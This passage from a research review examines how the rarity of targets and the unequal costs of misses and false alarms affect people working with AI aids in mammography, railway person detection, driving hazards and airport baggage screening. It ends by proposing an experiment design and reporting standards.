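| Lehman and colleagues, United States | 4.1 and 4.1 | 8.6% and 8.4% of women without cancer |
| PRAIM, Germany | 5.7 and 6.7 | 3.8% and 3.7% of all women |
| MASAI, Sweden | 5.0 and 6.4 | 1.9% and 2.1% of all women |

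The AI behind the recent gains evidently helped radiologists better tell which women had cancer, which early CAD did not do in ordinary American practice. In MASAI, radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers and made 83 more recalls, or about one extra recall per extra cancer. If radiologists read at work as they did in Evans and colleagues' test session, they would make about 110 false recalls per extra cancer, so a greater readiness to recall women cannot explain the gains.

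### More than prevalence changed

None of the four studies had the same radiologists use the same software on an enriched set, so there is no matched forecast to compare with the clinical outcome. The studies therefore don't show that enriched tests misjudged early CAD because cancers are rare in the clinic, or that the success of recent AI means the problem has gone away.

The software improved greatly between the American studies and the European ones, and reading practices also differed. American radiologists usually read alone and recalled about one healthy woman in ten, whereas the European programmes normally used two readers and recalled far fewer women. If an enriched test had predicted any of these results wrongly, the cause could have been the prevalence of cancer, the readers, the software or the way the clinic used it.

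MASAI's design also changed the prevalence radiologists faced. Suppose that six women in 1,000 have cancer and that an AI places 10% of examinations, containing 90% of the cancers, in a high-risk group. About 5.4% of the women in that group would have cancer, compared with about one in 1,500 of the rest. A radiologist who sees the score knows which group a case is in. Cancer prevalence in the high-risk group is closer to that of a low-prevalence laboratory task than to that of ordinary screening, and in the low-risk group it is lower than in any of the Warwick experiments.

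Over-reliance would do the most harm in that low-risk group, where only one radiologist read each mammogram in MASAI. The interval-cancer results are reassuring about the system as a whole, but they do not show how carefully radiologists checked the low-risk cases. An interval cancer may be one that the AI scored as low-risk and the radiologist missed, one that was hard for either to detect, or one that grew after the mammogram.

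## Do unequal error costs change judgement? Pedestrian and person detection

A train that fails to detect a person on the track will probably kill them, while needless braking may only make the train late. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, gives this contrast as a reason to expect people to judge an AI's misses more harshly than its false alarms. Needless braking can do more harm in a car than in a train, because another car may be close behind, but hitting a pedestrian is still far worse.

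How readily a system should brake also depends on how often a person is in the train's path. Suppose missing a person is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop. If one scene in 1,000 has a person in the path, the best-criterion formula gives a β of about 0.1, so the train should brake even when the evidence is several times likelier to come from an empty track. If only one scene in 100,000 has a person in the path, β is about 10, and the train should brake only on fairly strong evidence. Engineers can build this rule into a braking system, but people who judge these systems or watch the road themselves have to weigh the errors in their heads.

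### Judging an AI that looks for people near the tracks

Müller ran three experiments, each with 33 new participants. They saw 48 sequences of ten images from railway stations and a shunting yard, each image showing one to 15 people. Red patches, which Müller had placed by hand, marked the people that an AI had supposedly detected. Participants compared each marked image with the original and rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI had performed. They then rated the whole sequence and explained that rating in writing.

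An instruction video explained that the AI's only task was to detect people and that it could not judge whether they were in danger. In some sequences, the AI missed someone who was small, partly hidden or in an unusual posture, which Müller calls a plausible miss. In others, it missed someone in plain view, which is an implausible miss. In false alarms, the AI marked objects such as safety vests, posters or railway equipment. The table gives the average ratings of whole sequences.

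| What the AI did | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked everyone and nothing else | 95.0 | 95.1 | 95.8 |
| Made a plausible miss | 66.2 | 65.3 | 71.5 |
| Made an implausible miss | 53.9 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Raised a false alarm | Not tested | 78.8 | Not tested |
| Made a plausible miss and raised a false alarm | Not tested | Not tested | 65.1 |

Participants took almost 30 points off the AI's rating when it missed someone who was hard to see, and only about 12 more when it missed someone obvious. A false alarm alone lowered the rating by about 16 points, but a false alarm alongside a miss lowered it by only another six points.

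The position of the missed person mattered more than anything else Müller examined. These are the ratings from the second experiment. "In the train's path" means the train would hit the person or object if it passed.

| Position | Rating after a miss | Rating after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| In the train's path, under 40 metres away | 38.3 | Too few cases |
| In the train's path, 40–80 metres away | 53.4 | Too few cases |
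| In the train's path, over 80 metres away | 56.6 | Too few cases |
| Outside the path, under 40 metres away | 68.5 | 77.8 |
| Outside the path, 40–80 metres away | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| Outside the path, over 80 metres away | 80.1 | 81.8 |

Outside the train's path, participants rated misses significantly worse than false alarms only when the person or object was close. Most of the overall gap between the two errors therefore came from people in the path. Only two of the 48 sequences had a falsely marked object in the path, so the experiment barely tested the kind of false alarm that would make a train stop.

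Several earlier studies that Müller cites found instead that false alarms harmed people's performance and their trust in a system more than misses did. The airport screeners who ignored true alarms after many false ones fit that pattern. But those screeners had to deal with each alarm, whereas Müller's participants could see every mistake at a glance and never had to stop a train.

The ratings also give little idea of how much worse people think a miss is. In the second experiment, missing someone close by in the train's path lowered the AI's rating by about 57 points, 3.5 times as much as a false alarm did. A death is far more than 3.5 times as bad as a delay, but the scale stops at zero, so the ratings can't show a ratio in the thousands.

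Participants seem to have rated the AI on avoiding collisions, although its assigned job was to find people. Müller warns that safety auditors might do the same and pass a detector that often misses people beside the track, who may step onto it a moment later. However, Hullman and colleagues' standard suggests some caution about calling these ratings biased, because participants knew the AI's task but were not told how many points to deduct for each kind of miss. A participant who thinks a miss on the tracks deserves a lower mark is disagreeing with an unstated scoring rule.

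Position was also correlated with other features of the images. People who were hard to see tended to be farther away, and the sequences with large groups tended to show people crossing the tracks. The participants were laypeople, and Müller expects railway experts might weigh danger even more heavily.

The experiments have two main limits for predicting behaviour at work. People appeared in every image, so participants had no rare target to look for, and participants rated the AI without relying on it to make a decision. The experiments show that people care about the consequences of a miss even when told to judge something narrower, but they do not test whether that concern makes anyone search harder.

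### Rare hazards on the road

*Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022) tested people's own ability to spot danger. Song and Wolfe later reanalysed the data from its experiments. Drivers watched brief dashcam clips that ended just before the recording driver visibly reacted, and reported any hazard that would need a response, such as a pedestrian in the road or a car braking suddenly. In the main experiment, 16 drivers did this once with hazards in 50% of the clips and once with hazards in 4%.

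| | Hazards in 50% of clips | Hazards in 4% of clips |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards missed | 18.2% | 39.7% |
| False alarms | 8.6% | 1.4% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.31 | 2.53 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.24 | 0.99 |

The drivers' miss rate was more than twice as high when hazards were rare as at 50% prevalence, although they could distinguish hazards from ordinary scenes about equally well in both conditions. Lack of practice does not explain the difference, just as it did not in Wolfe and colleagues' search for tools, because drivers missed only 18.9% of the hazards in their first 40 clips at 50% prevalence.

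Whether the drivers were wrong to become stricter depends on how bad each error is. In 500 clips with 20 hazards, the change in error rates means about four more missed hazards and 35 fewer false alarms. This exchange is worthwhile only if a missed hazard is less than about eight times as bad as a false alarm. It would be a poor exchange on the road, where a miss could kill a pedestrian and a false alarm might mean a moment of braking. But nobody in the experiment could crash, and the feedback gave both errors the same label, "incorrect".

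The researchers also tested a warning about misses with another 32 drivers, who watched clips with hazards at 10% and 1% prevalence. Half first read that people often miss rare events and that it was important to look for the rare hazards. Across both groups, drivers missed 36.6% of hazards at 10% prevalence and 56.9% at 1%, and the warning made no reliable difference. With 16 people in each group and only five hazards per person at 1%, a modest benefit could have gone undetected, but the warning clearly did not solve the problem of missed rare hazards.

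Unlike people watching clips, real drivers control the car and see the scene develop. Kosovicheva and colleagues describe an earlier simulator study by Beanland and colleagues in which participants drove a route and reported every bus and motorcycle. Participants were slower to notice whichever vehicle was rare, so actively driving did not remove the effect of prevalence. However, those targets were harmless, and a slower response is not the same as a miss.

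### Supervising a car that drives itself

A person supervising an automated car has to look for a different target, a failure by the car. As long as the system keeps driving normally, its behaviour amounts to a continuous "clear" signal, and the person has to notice unaided when that signal is wrong.

Paavola and Moore (2025) studied a much simpler version of this sort of watching in *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*. Participants monitored eight to 20 grey discs that kept fading and brightening, and pressed a key when one stayed faint for too long. People for whom these events were less common (a probability of 25% instead of 75%) performed worse. The low-prevalence effect therefore also occurs when people watch a changing display without a break between cases.

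The researchers then asked half of the participants to respond to occasional red circles as well, an idea borrowed from lifeguard training and similar to the attention checks that a car might give its driver. This made the low-prevalence effect smaller, but only because participants missed more of the common events while missing just as many of the rare ones as before. A safety team that looked only at the gap in miss rates between common and rare events would have mistaken this for an improvement. The study is so far only a conference abstract, and even its rarer events were far more common than failures of a working automated car.

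In March 2018, a test car fitted with Uber's own automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 100 metres away and travelling at 45 mph. It kept tracking her but never identified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path.

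The woman in the driver's seat was there to take over if the system failed. She had been looking down towards her phone and looked up about one second before the crash. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

The agency gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and described it as a typical effect of automation complacency, a decline in people's monitoring of a system that usually works. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, overseeing its operators ineffectively and doing too little about complacency. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each test car to one less than five months before the crash, while other companies such as Cruise used two.

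Uber's engineers had also chosen between misses and false alarms. *Blind Spot*, an article about the crash, reports that they had disabled the system's emergency steering and braking because these behaved erratically. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking. These decisions spared the test cars some needless braking but left emergencies to an operator who had little to do most of the time. About 0.2 seconds before impact, the system alerted the operator that the car was slowing down.

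After the crash, Uber made Volvo's safety systems available again during automated driving. It told the NTSB that its new software would have recognised the pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. If so, better software would have helped more than a stronger warning to the operator.

The operator in Tempe looked away from the road even though a miss could kill someone. In any given minute, looking away from a car that nearly always drives well will probably do no harm, and each uneventful minute makes looking away seem safer. We cannot learn from a single crash how often supervisors stop watching, or whether this operator would have used her phone in an ordinary car.

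### Rewards for finding rare targets

Researchers cannot put lives at risk in the laboratory, so they usually vary the consequences of errors with points or money. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, tested whether higher rewards could make up for rarity. In each of four online experiments, 36 people looked for three household objects, such as a kettle, a helmet and a radio. Half of the displays contained one of the three. In the experiments that varied prevalence, the most common object appeared in 70% of the displays that contained a target, the next in 20% and the rarest in 10%.

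In the key experiment, participants earned one point for finding the most common object, two for the next most common and seven for the rarest, if they answered within a second. The rarest object appeared a seventh as often as the most common, so someone who cared only about expected points should have given both the same priority. Participants still missed the rarest object more often.

The size of the two influences can be estimated from the study's regression coefficients, as in this table.

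| How the targets differed | Odds of a miss |
|---|---|
| Prevalence only | 7.4 times as high for the rarest as for the commonest |
| Reward only | 1.9 times as high for the one-point target as for the seven-point target |
| Both, with the rarest worth the most | 3.8 times as high for the rarest as for the commonest |

A sevenfold difference in prevalence thus had a much larger effect than a sevenfold difference in reward. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 3.9, almost exactly the figure for the combined experiment. This suggests that the reward worked as well for rare targets as it did when all targets were equally common, but was too weak to cancel out their rarity. The estimates are rough, because they come from separate groups of people, and Hadjipanayi and colleagues decided to compare the groups only after seeing the results.

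The experiment also made a miss only mildly worse than a false alarm. Participants who raised a false alarm missed out on the average of 3.3 points they would have earned for correctly answering that no target was present. Those who missed the rarest object lost seven points, about twice as much. Half of the displays contained a target, so participants often answered "present". The experiment is therefore more informative about finding a rare kind of target among common ones, like an unusual weapon among water bottles, than about a job in which there is almost never anything to report.

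In *Homo economicus in visual search*, Koch and Perona (2009) reached the opposite conclusion. They asked participants to find a familiar object in a cluttered scene, and varied how often it appeared and what participants gained or lost. Participants detected the object less often when it was rare, but larger rewards for finding it restored the detection rate. A model that assumes people maximise their expected reward predicted the results accurately.

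The studies used different tasks and rewards, which may explain the disagreement. Hadjipanayi and colleagues note that the earlier work used a single target, which is easier to keep in mind than three. Under that work's "Airport" scoring scheme, they add, participants lost more points for a miss than for a false alarm. In their own experiments, participants earned nothing for a mistake but lost no points. They also cite other studies in which rewards failed to overcome the effect of rarity, so their result is not an isolated one.

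Two related findings provide only limited evidence about rarity. *Gazing at Rewards* (2025) reports that people collecting many targets that differed in value and prevalence earned close to the most possible. But they were choosing which visible targets to collect, which is different from deciding whether a display contains a target. *Optimal reward harvesting in complex perceptual environments* (Navalpakkam, Koch and colleagues, 2010) studied how people combine value with visual saliency, or how much a target stands out, although Hadjipanayi and colleagues cite it as evidence that people combine value and prevalence almost perfectly.

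None of these participants had advice from an AI. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) includes costs in a model of advice-taking, but tests it in a simulation. The simulated adviser takes into account how likely a person is to accept its advice and how much time an expert spends resolving a disagreement with it, and it withholds advice when the expected benefit is too small. A simple comparison of misses and false alarms leaves out this time, which an expert spends even when correctly rejecting a false alarm. But the researchers supplied the simulated experts' behaviour, so the results cannot show whether a real screener who loses more for a miss will check "clear" verdicts more carefully.

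Such a test would need much larger cost differences than those in the reward experiments. In the screening task described earlier, at 1% prevalence, a participant who thought they saw a weapon should overrule the aid's "clear" verdict only if a miss was at least 170 times as bad as a false alarm. Raising the penalty for a miss from two to seven times that for a false alarm would therefore give a rational participant no reason to change their answer.

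### Why points may not stand in for lives

The rewards in these experiments are often tiny. Hadjipanayi and colleagues gave participants one lottery ticket per point, with three £25 prizes. If all 36 participants in the key experiment had earned every available point and shared one draw, each ticket would have been worth about a fifth of a penny, and finding the rarest object would have been worth about a penny and a half. Unsurprisingly, rewards this small did not make people search as though lives were at stake.

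Larger payments would not solve the problem entirely, because people may not value points in proportion to their number. Koch and Perona found that people made the best choices only when the analysis allowed for this. If a researcher sets a penalty of 100 points for a miss and one point for a false alarm, participants may not see the miss as 100 times worse. The researcher can't know the effective cost ratio without measuring how participants perceive the points.

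Participants who earn points also get feedback that people may not get at work. Hadjipanayi and colleagues told participants after every answer whether they had earned a reward. Such feedback tends to make people less willing to report rare targets, so an experiment that uses rewards to make misses more costly could also make people miss more often.

Laboratory tasks and real screening also differ in who bears the consequences of an error. Participants lose their own points whether they miss a target or raise a false alarm. When a screener misses a weapon, other people may die, while the screener personally deals with the queue and the annoyed passenger after each false alarm. The screener may feel the effects of false alarms every day but never experience those of a miss. A payment scheme that copied only the total harm of each error would leave out this difference.

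These problems do not all bias laboratory results in the same direction. People might search much harder to prevent a death than to earn a penny, in which case laboratory studies overstate how many rare targets people miss in real use. But the radiologists studied by Evans and colleagues missed more cancers at work, where real patients were at stake, than in the laboratory, so raising the stakes does not necessarily remove the problem. The evidence also gives no reason to assume that screeners would respond to danger as participants respond to points.

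### Working out cost ratios from practice

Researchers can instead look at what people already do. Suppose that a radiologist recalls any woman with at least a 2% chance of cancer. At exactly 2%, the radiologist recalls 49 healthy women for each woman with cancer. If that is as far as the radiologist is willing to go, they are treating a missed cancer as 49 times as bad as a false recall. In general, if q is the lowest probability at which someone acts,

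cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm = (1 − q) / q

Few professionals state such a threshold, but we can estimate the ratio from their error rates by rearranging the best-criterion formula:

cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm = ((1 − p) / p) × e^(−c × d′)

In the standard group of Sweden's MASAI trial, radiologists detected 73.8% of the known cancers and falsely recalled about 1.5% of healthy women. These rates give a d′ of about 2.8 and a criterion of about 0.77. With 6.8 known cancers per 1,000 women, the formula implies that the screening programme treated a missed cancer as about 17 times as bad as a false recall. If the evidence varies more among cancers than among healthy women, as Kundel suggested, the estimate rises to about 28.

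A simpler method is to count the false recalls for each cancer found, but this underestimates the cost ratio. The Swedish figure of about three is an average that includes obvious cancers, which radiologists would recall under any policy. The ratio depends on the borderline cases, where the programme could find one more cancer only by recalling many more healthy women.

The simple count does show how much practice varies. In Fenton and colleagues' American data, radiologists without CAD made about 24 false recalls for each cancer they found, eight times the Swedish figure. American radiologists may think a missed cancer is worse, or they may fear being sued for one. Reading alone instead of in pairs may also contribute, since less accurate reading produces more false recalls for the same number of cancers found. An experimenter who takes a cost ratio from screening practice would therefore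 have to specify whose practice it reflects.

A more serious problem is that the formula assumes people set the best criterion for their costs. Kosovicheva and colleagues' drivers judged the same kinds of hazards in both sessions, yet their results imply that a miss was about 0.6 times as bad as a false alarm at 50% prevalence and twice as bad at 4%. The drivers presumably did not change their minds about how bad a miss was. When hazards were rare, they needed more evidence before reporting one, but they adjusted by less than would be optimal under the formula, which makes them look more worried about misses. The Swedish estimate could be too high for the same reason.

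Whether the low-prevalence effect is a problem can depend on the ratio chosen. If Evans and colleagues' radiologists had read at work as they did in the test, they would have made about 110 false recalls for each extra cancer found. That is too many by the Swedish ratio of 17, or even 28, so their stricter reading at work was the better policy. It was the worse policy if a missed cancer is considered 200 times as bad as a false recall.

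Researchers cannot settle that disagreement by setting the ratio from current practice, because doing so assumes that current practice is right. To find out whether radiologists recall too few women, they need a separate estimate, based for example on how much harm a delayed diagnosis does or how patients weigh it against a needless recall.

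## Study designs that could settle the dispute

To study how people search for rare targets, researchers need cases that they know contain a target, but adding such cases makes targets less rare. Airports face this trade-off in their quality checks.

### Projecting threats into real bags

Threat image projection (TIP), the quality check mentioned earlier, merges a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb with the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and a message shows whether the threat was a projection. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the projected image. Otherwise, staff search the bag or test it for traces of explosives. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) report in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* that a message also appears when a screener doesn't spot a projection in time.

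Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million threat image projections (TIP) seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more projections also tended to find more of the real items. A screener whose TIP score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

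However, TIP scores were too high to use as a direct estimate of detection. Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests but a larger share of the projections, around 90% by the later years. Some of this gap may come from how the airport's testers chose and hid the items, but unrealistic projections probably contribute. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 projections. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic, for example because a gun lay in plain view on a small purse. They judged 65% unrealistic when the threat was projected onto loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was projected into a bag. Researchers could therefore avoid most of the problem by analysing only the projections into bags.

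TIP also makes threats more common, which changes the conditions it is meant to sample. Airports typically project threats into 1–4% of bags, and the airport that Buser and colleagues studied used 2.9%, or about one bag in 34. Real bombs are far rarer. TIP scores therefore measure how well screeners search when they expect a threat every few minutes, and raising that expectation is one of the system's purposes. Individual items are still rare, though. Each of the airport's image libraries held about 1,000 images, with four views of each item. If the system chose among them evenly, a given item would appear in about one bag in 8,600. TIP could therefore help researchers study the ultra-rare items that players missed so often in the phone game.

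It could also show how screeners respond when an AI misses a threat. Screeners at this airport saw an average of 345 projections every six months, so if an aid missed 10% of them, each screener would see about 35 of its misses in that time. An airport could also hide the aid's mark on some projected threats without endangering anyone. But the screeners in Buser and colleagues' study used machines without automated explosives detection, so nobody knows whether TIP scores predict performance as well when screeners have an aid.

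The messages are another problem, because they would tell screeners about AI misses they would otherwise never discover. An airport could delay the messages about missed projections, but not those about detected ones, since the screener needs to know whether to search the bag. TIP also produced no usable false-alarm rate in this study, because it recorded only the total number of rejected bags, and screeners rejected many of these for ordinary reasons, such as a large bottle of liquid.

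### Scattering known targets through a task

Laboratory researchers can insert known targets too. Wolfe's group tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one that worked was interrupting the task with bursts of frequent targets and feedback. The bursts also increased false alarms.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, published in January 2026, reports four experiments that scattered the extra targets through the task instead. In the first, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 images, 10% of which contained a T, and received no feedback on these images. In one version, the researchers mixed in 50 "probe" images, all of which contained a T, and told the students after each probe whether they had found it. This led students to find more of the targets in the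 ordinary images. A single block of 50 extra images, half with a target, worked about as well.

In the second experiment, participants looked for either a T or an O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the probes. There was no benefit for a letter that never appeared in them. Eye tracking in the third experiment suggested that this was because participants looked first at items that resembled the letter they saw most often in the probes. With probes, they failed to look at 12.5% of the targets, down from 17.8% without them, although they did not inspect more items before giving up. Probes showing guns might therefore do little to help a screener find an unusual explosive.

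In the fourth experiment, probes raised the share of targets found from 68.7% to 74.4%. Participants found the commonly probed letter more often even without feedback, so part of the benefit seems to come from making the target more common. Feedback may still matter for letters that seldom appear in the probes, since only participants who received it improved on those letters.

The researchers suggest that probes improve sensitivity, because false alarms did not rise. But false alarms were too rare for them to calculate d′ or the criterion. If the false-alarm rate had risen from 1% to about 1.5%, a lower criterion could explain the whole gain in the fourth experiment, assuming bell curves of equal width. That rise is less than one extra false alarm per participant, so the researchers could easily have missed it.

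Probes are more useful for improving search than for measuring it. In the first experiment, the probes raised overall prevalence from 10% to 25%, so results on the ordinary images no longer reflected how people search at 10% prevalence. A researcher who wants to measure performance without changing it must use few probes and accept a slow study, as Evans and colleagues did when they spread their inserted cancers over nine months.

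### Catch trials in breast screening

In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) tested whether images with known targets could replace a second reader. In the Australian programme, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settled disagreements. The alternative had one initial reader per image and used the time saved for catch trials, extra images that always contained a target and came with feedback. These raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%.

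The volunteers, mostly students, knew why the catch trials had been added. They looked for a T on a noisy background in the first experiment and for a fuzzy disc that imitated a tumour in the second. In both experiments, catch trials appeared to increase the share of targets found. With the imitation tumours, however, false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and d′ did not improve. Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial.

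Each experiment had only seven pairs of initial readers, and the two procedures differed in their reviewing rules as well as in prevalence. Under double reading, a target counted as found if both readers reported it, or if one reader and the reviewer did. With catch trials, a target counted as found if one reader and either of two reviewers reported it. This difference could have affected both error rates.

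A flat d′ also does not show whether a procedure is worth using. If a miss is harmful enough, finding more targets can be an improvement even with more false alarms.

### Reweighting the error rates

Researchers can make that judgement by measuring the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately, then weighting them for the workplace they care about. If p is the prevalence and correct answers cost nothing, the expected cost per case is

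p × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a balanced experiment compares two AI aids. People using aid A miss 15% of targets and raise false alarms on 5% of harmless cases. People using aid B miss 5% and raise false alarms on 20%. The table gives the total cost over 10,000 cases, counting each false alarm as 1.

| Prevalence | Cost of a miss | Total cost with A | Total cost with B | Better aid |
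|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1,000 | 1,250 | A |
| 1% | 1 | 510 | 1,985 | A |
| 1% | 500 | 7,995 | 4,480 | B |

Aid A is more accurate in the balanced experiment, and its lead grows when targets are rare. At 1% prevalence, people using A would miss ten more targets than people using B but raise 1,485 fewer false alarms, so B is better whenever a miss is more than about 149 times as bad as a false alarm. An airport that chose the more accurate aid in the balanced experiment could easily buy the wrong one.

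The calculation needs no new data, but it assumes that both error rates stay the same when targets become rare. In the last row, B would lose its advantage if its users' miss rate rose from 5% to just over 12% while A's figures stayed the same. Such a rise is plausible, since the miss rate rose by even more among Kunar and colleagues' volunteers who used an aid when cancers became rare.

Researchers can partly allow for such changes by estimating how misses and false alarms trade off. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, asked 31 airport screeners to be readier than usual to report a threat. Their d′ fell, even though the instruction should not have changed their ability to recognise threats. Their score stayed constant on a measure that used the slope of 0.6 discussed earlier, which allows for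 more variation among threats than among harmless bags. In a second experiment with 124 screeners, the estimated slope was 0.5. Using 0.5 instead of 0.6 in the earlier example would only slightly raise the estimated share of rare targets found, from 64% to 68%.

This correction accounts for changes in how much evidence people require, but not for changes in how long they search or how carefully they check bags that an AI has cleared. Eye tracking showed that the instruction changed screeners' decisions about the objects they looked at, but not whether they looked at the threat. Rarity, by contrast, can also make people end a search early.

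### An experiment that could separate the views

To find out when reweighting works, researchers could vary four conditions in one large experiment and randomly assign people to every combination.

| Condition | Versions |
|---|---|
| Prevalence | 50%, 10% or 1% |
| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | 1, 99 or 1,000 |
| Feedback | After every answer, or only after the participant answers "search" |
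| AI advice | None, or an aid that misses 10% of targets and flags 10% of harmless images |

For an ideal observer, the cost ratio of 99 exactly offsets a prevalence of 1%. At the ratio of 1,000, a rational participant would overrule some wrong "clear" verdicts that they would accept at 99. Giving feedback only after "search" answers imitates the uneven feedback at a checkpoint. The researchers would have to hide the running score, since a sudden loss of points would reveal a miss.

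With 100 people in each of the 36 combinations and 1,000 images per person, every group with an aid would encounter at least 100 AI misses, enough to estimate how often people accept them to within about ten percentage points. At ten seconds an image, the experiment would take 10,000 hours of participants' time, so it would suit a phone game or labelling app better than a university laboratory. A smaller first study of 800 people could compare only 50% prevalence at equal costs with 1% prevalence at a cost ratio of 99, keeping both kinds of feedback and both AI conditions.

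A study must keep the aid's hit rate and false-alarm rate the same at every prevalence, which Kokje and colleagues' experiment did not do. The researchers should also choose at random which targets the aid misses for each person. They could then compare how often people find the same target when the aid marks it, when the aid misses it, and when they have no aid. The drawback of random misses is that real aids may tend to miss the targets that people also find difficult.

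Search time would provide further evidence, because it does not depend on the few AI misses. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, measured it in pairs of people who inspected the same images one after the other. Second inspectors who could see the first inspector's marks searched for less time, although the pairs still found more targets than people working alone. In the proposed experiment, the aid would clear about 890 images for each participant at 1% prevalence, enough to show whether people search them less thoroughly.

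The key comparison is between a task with 50% prevalence, where misses and false alarms cost the same, and a task with 1% prevalence, where a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm. Critics and defenders of balanced tasks would expect different results from this comparison.

| Result at 1% prevalence | Critics of balanced tasks | Defenders of balanced tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Targets missed without AI | More than at 50% | About the same |
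| AI misses accepted | More than at 50% | About the same |
| Correct alarms dismissed | More than at 50% | About the same |
| Time spent on images the AI cleared | Less than at 50% | About the same |
| Cost calculated by reweighting the balanced results | Too low | About right |

The defenders' column describes their strongest claim. Defenders who claim only that balanced tasks measure sensitivity would accept a change in the miss rate if the slope-corrected measure stayed constant.

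Hullman and colleagues address what researchers may conclude, and do not predict whether misses will rise. They say researchers must tell participants the prevalence, the payoffs and the aid's error rates. A study could test whether this matters by telling an extra group only that the AI is "90% accurate". If this group used the aid differently from fully informed participants, results from experiments that omit the information would depend partly on what people guessed. If the groups behaved alike, omitting it might do little practical harm.

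Comparing the two kinds of feedback would show whether the full feedback common in laboratories makes studies overstate or understate misses at a checkpoint. Testing three prevalences (50%, 10% and 1%) would help researchers extrapolate below 1%. If the effect depends on percentage points, most of the change in the miss rate should occur between 50% and 10%. If each tenfold drop has the same effect, the change should be larger between 10% and 1%.

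If people respond too weakly to the cost ratio, the rarity of threats may be affecting their decisions more than the rewards do, as it did in the experiment by Hadjipanayi and colleagues, or people may not value points in proportion to their number. The researchers could test the second explanation by raising the ratio from 1 to 99 at 50% prevalence and measuring how far people shift their criterion. If they shift it too little even then, how people value points may partly explain the extra misses at 1% prevalence.

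Even this experiment would involve volunteers who work for a few hours and whose mistakes would endanger no one. It would need a follow-up in the workplace, using projected threats or inserted cancers, to show whether professionals behave the same way after months of using an aid.

### What papers should report

Most researchers will never run an experiment this large, but they can make smaller ones easier to interpret and combine. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that existing reporting checklists largely leave out the instructions users received, how much autonomy the AI had, and how people accepted or changed its output. For tasks where targets are rare or some errors are worse than others, a paper should report at least the items in this table. The examples describe one group in the proposed experiment.

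| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Prevalence, overall and for each kind of target | 1% of images contain a weapon: 0.6% a gun and 0.4% a knife |
| What participants knew | The prevalence, the payoffs and the aid's two error rates, given before the first image |
| Payoffs, and whether the researchers judged decisions by the same rule | 99 points lost for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, with the same rule for both purposes |
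| Feedback | Only after "search" answers, with the total score at the end |
| The AI's errors by type, and how often people accepted each type | On average 1 miss and 99 false alarms per participant, with separate acceptance rates |

Under the guidelines, researchers should also state which people, tasks, workplaces and AI systems their findings should apply to. A team that tested students might claim only that an interface reduced misses among untrained people when half the images contained a weapon. If the team also reported the two final error rates separately, an airport could put its own prevalence and costs into the formula and calculate how much the rates would have to change before it should choose a different aid.
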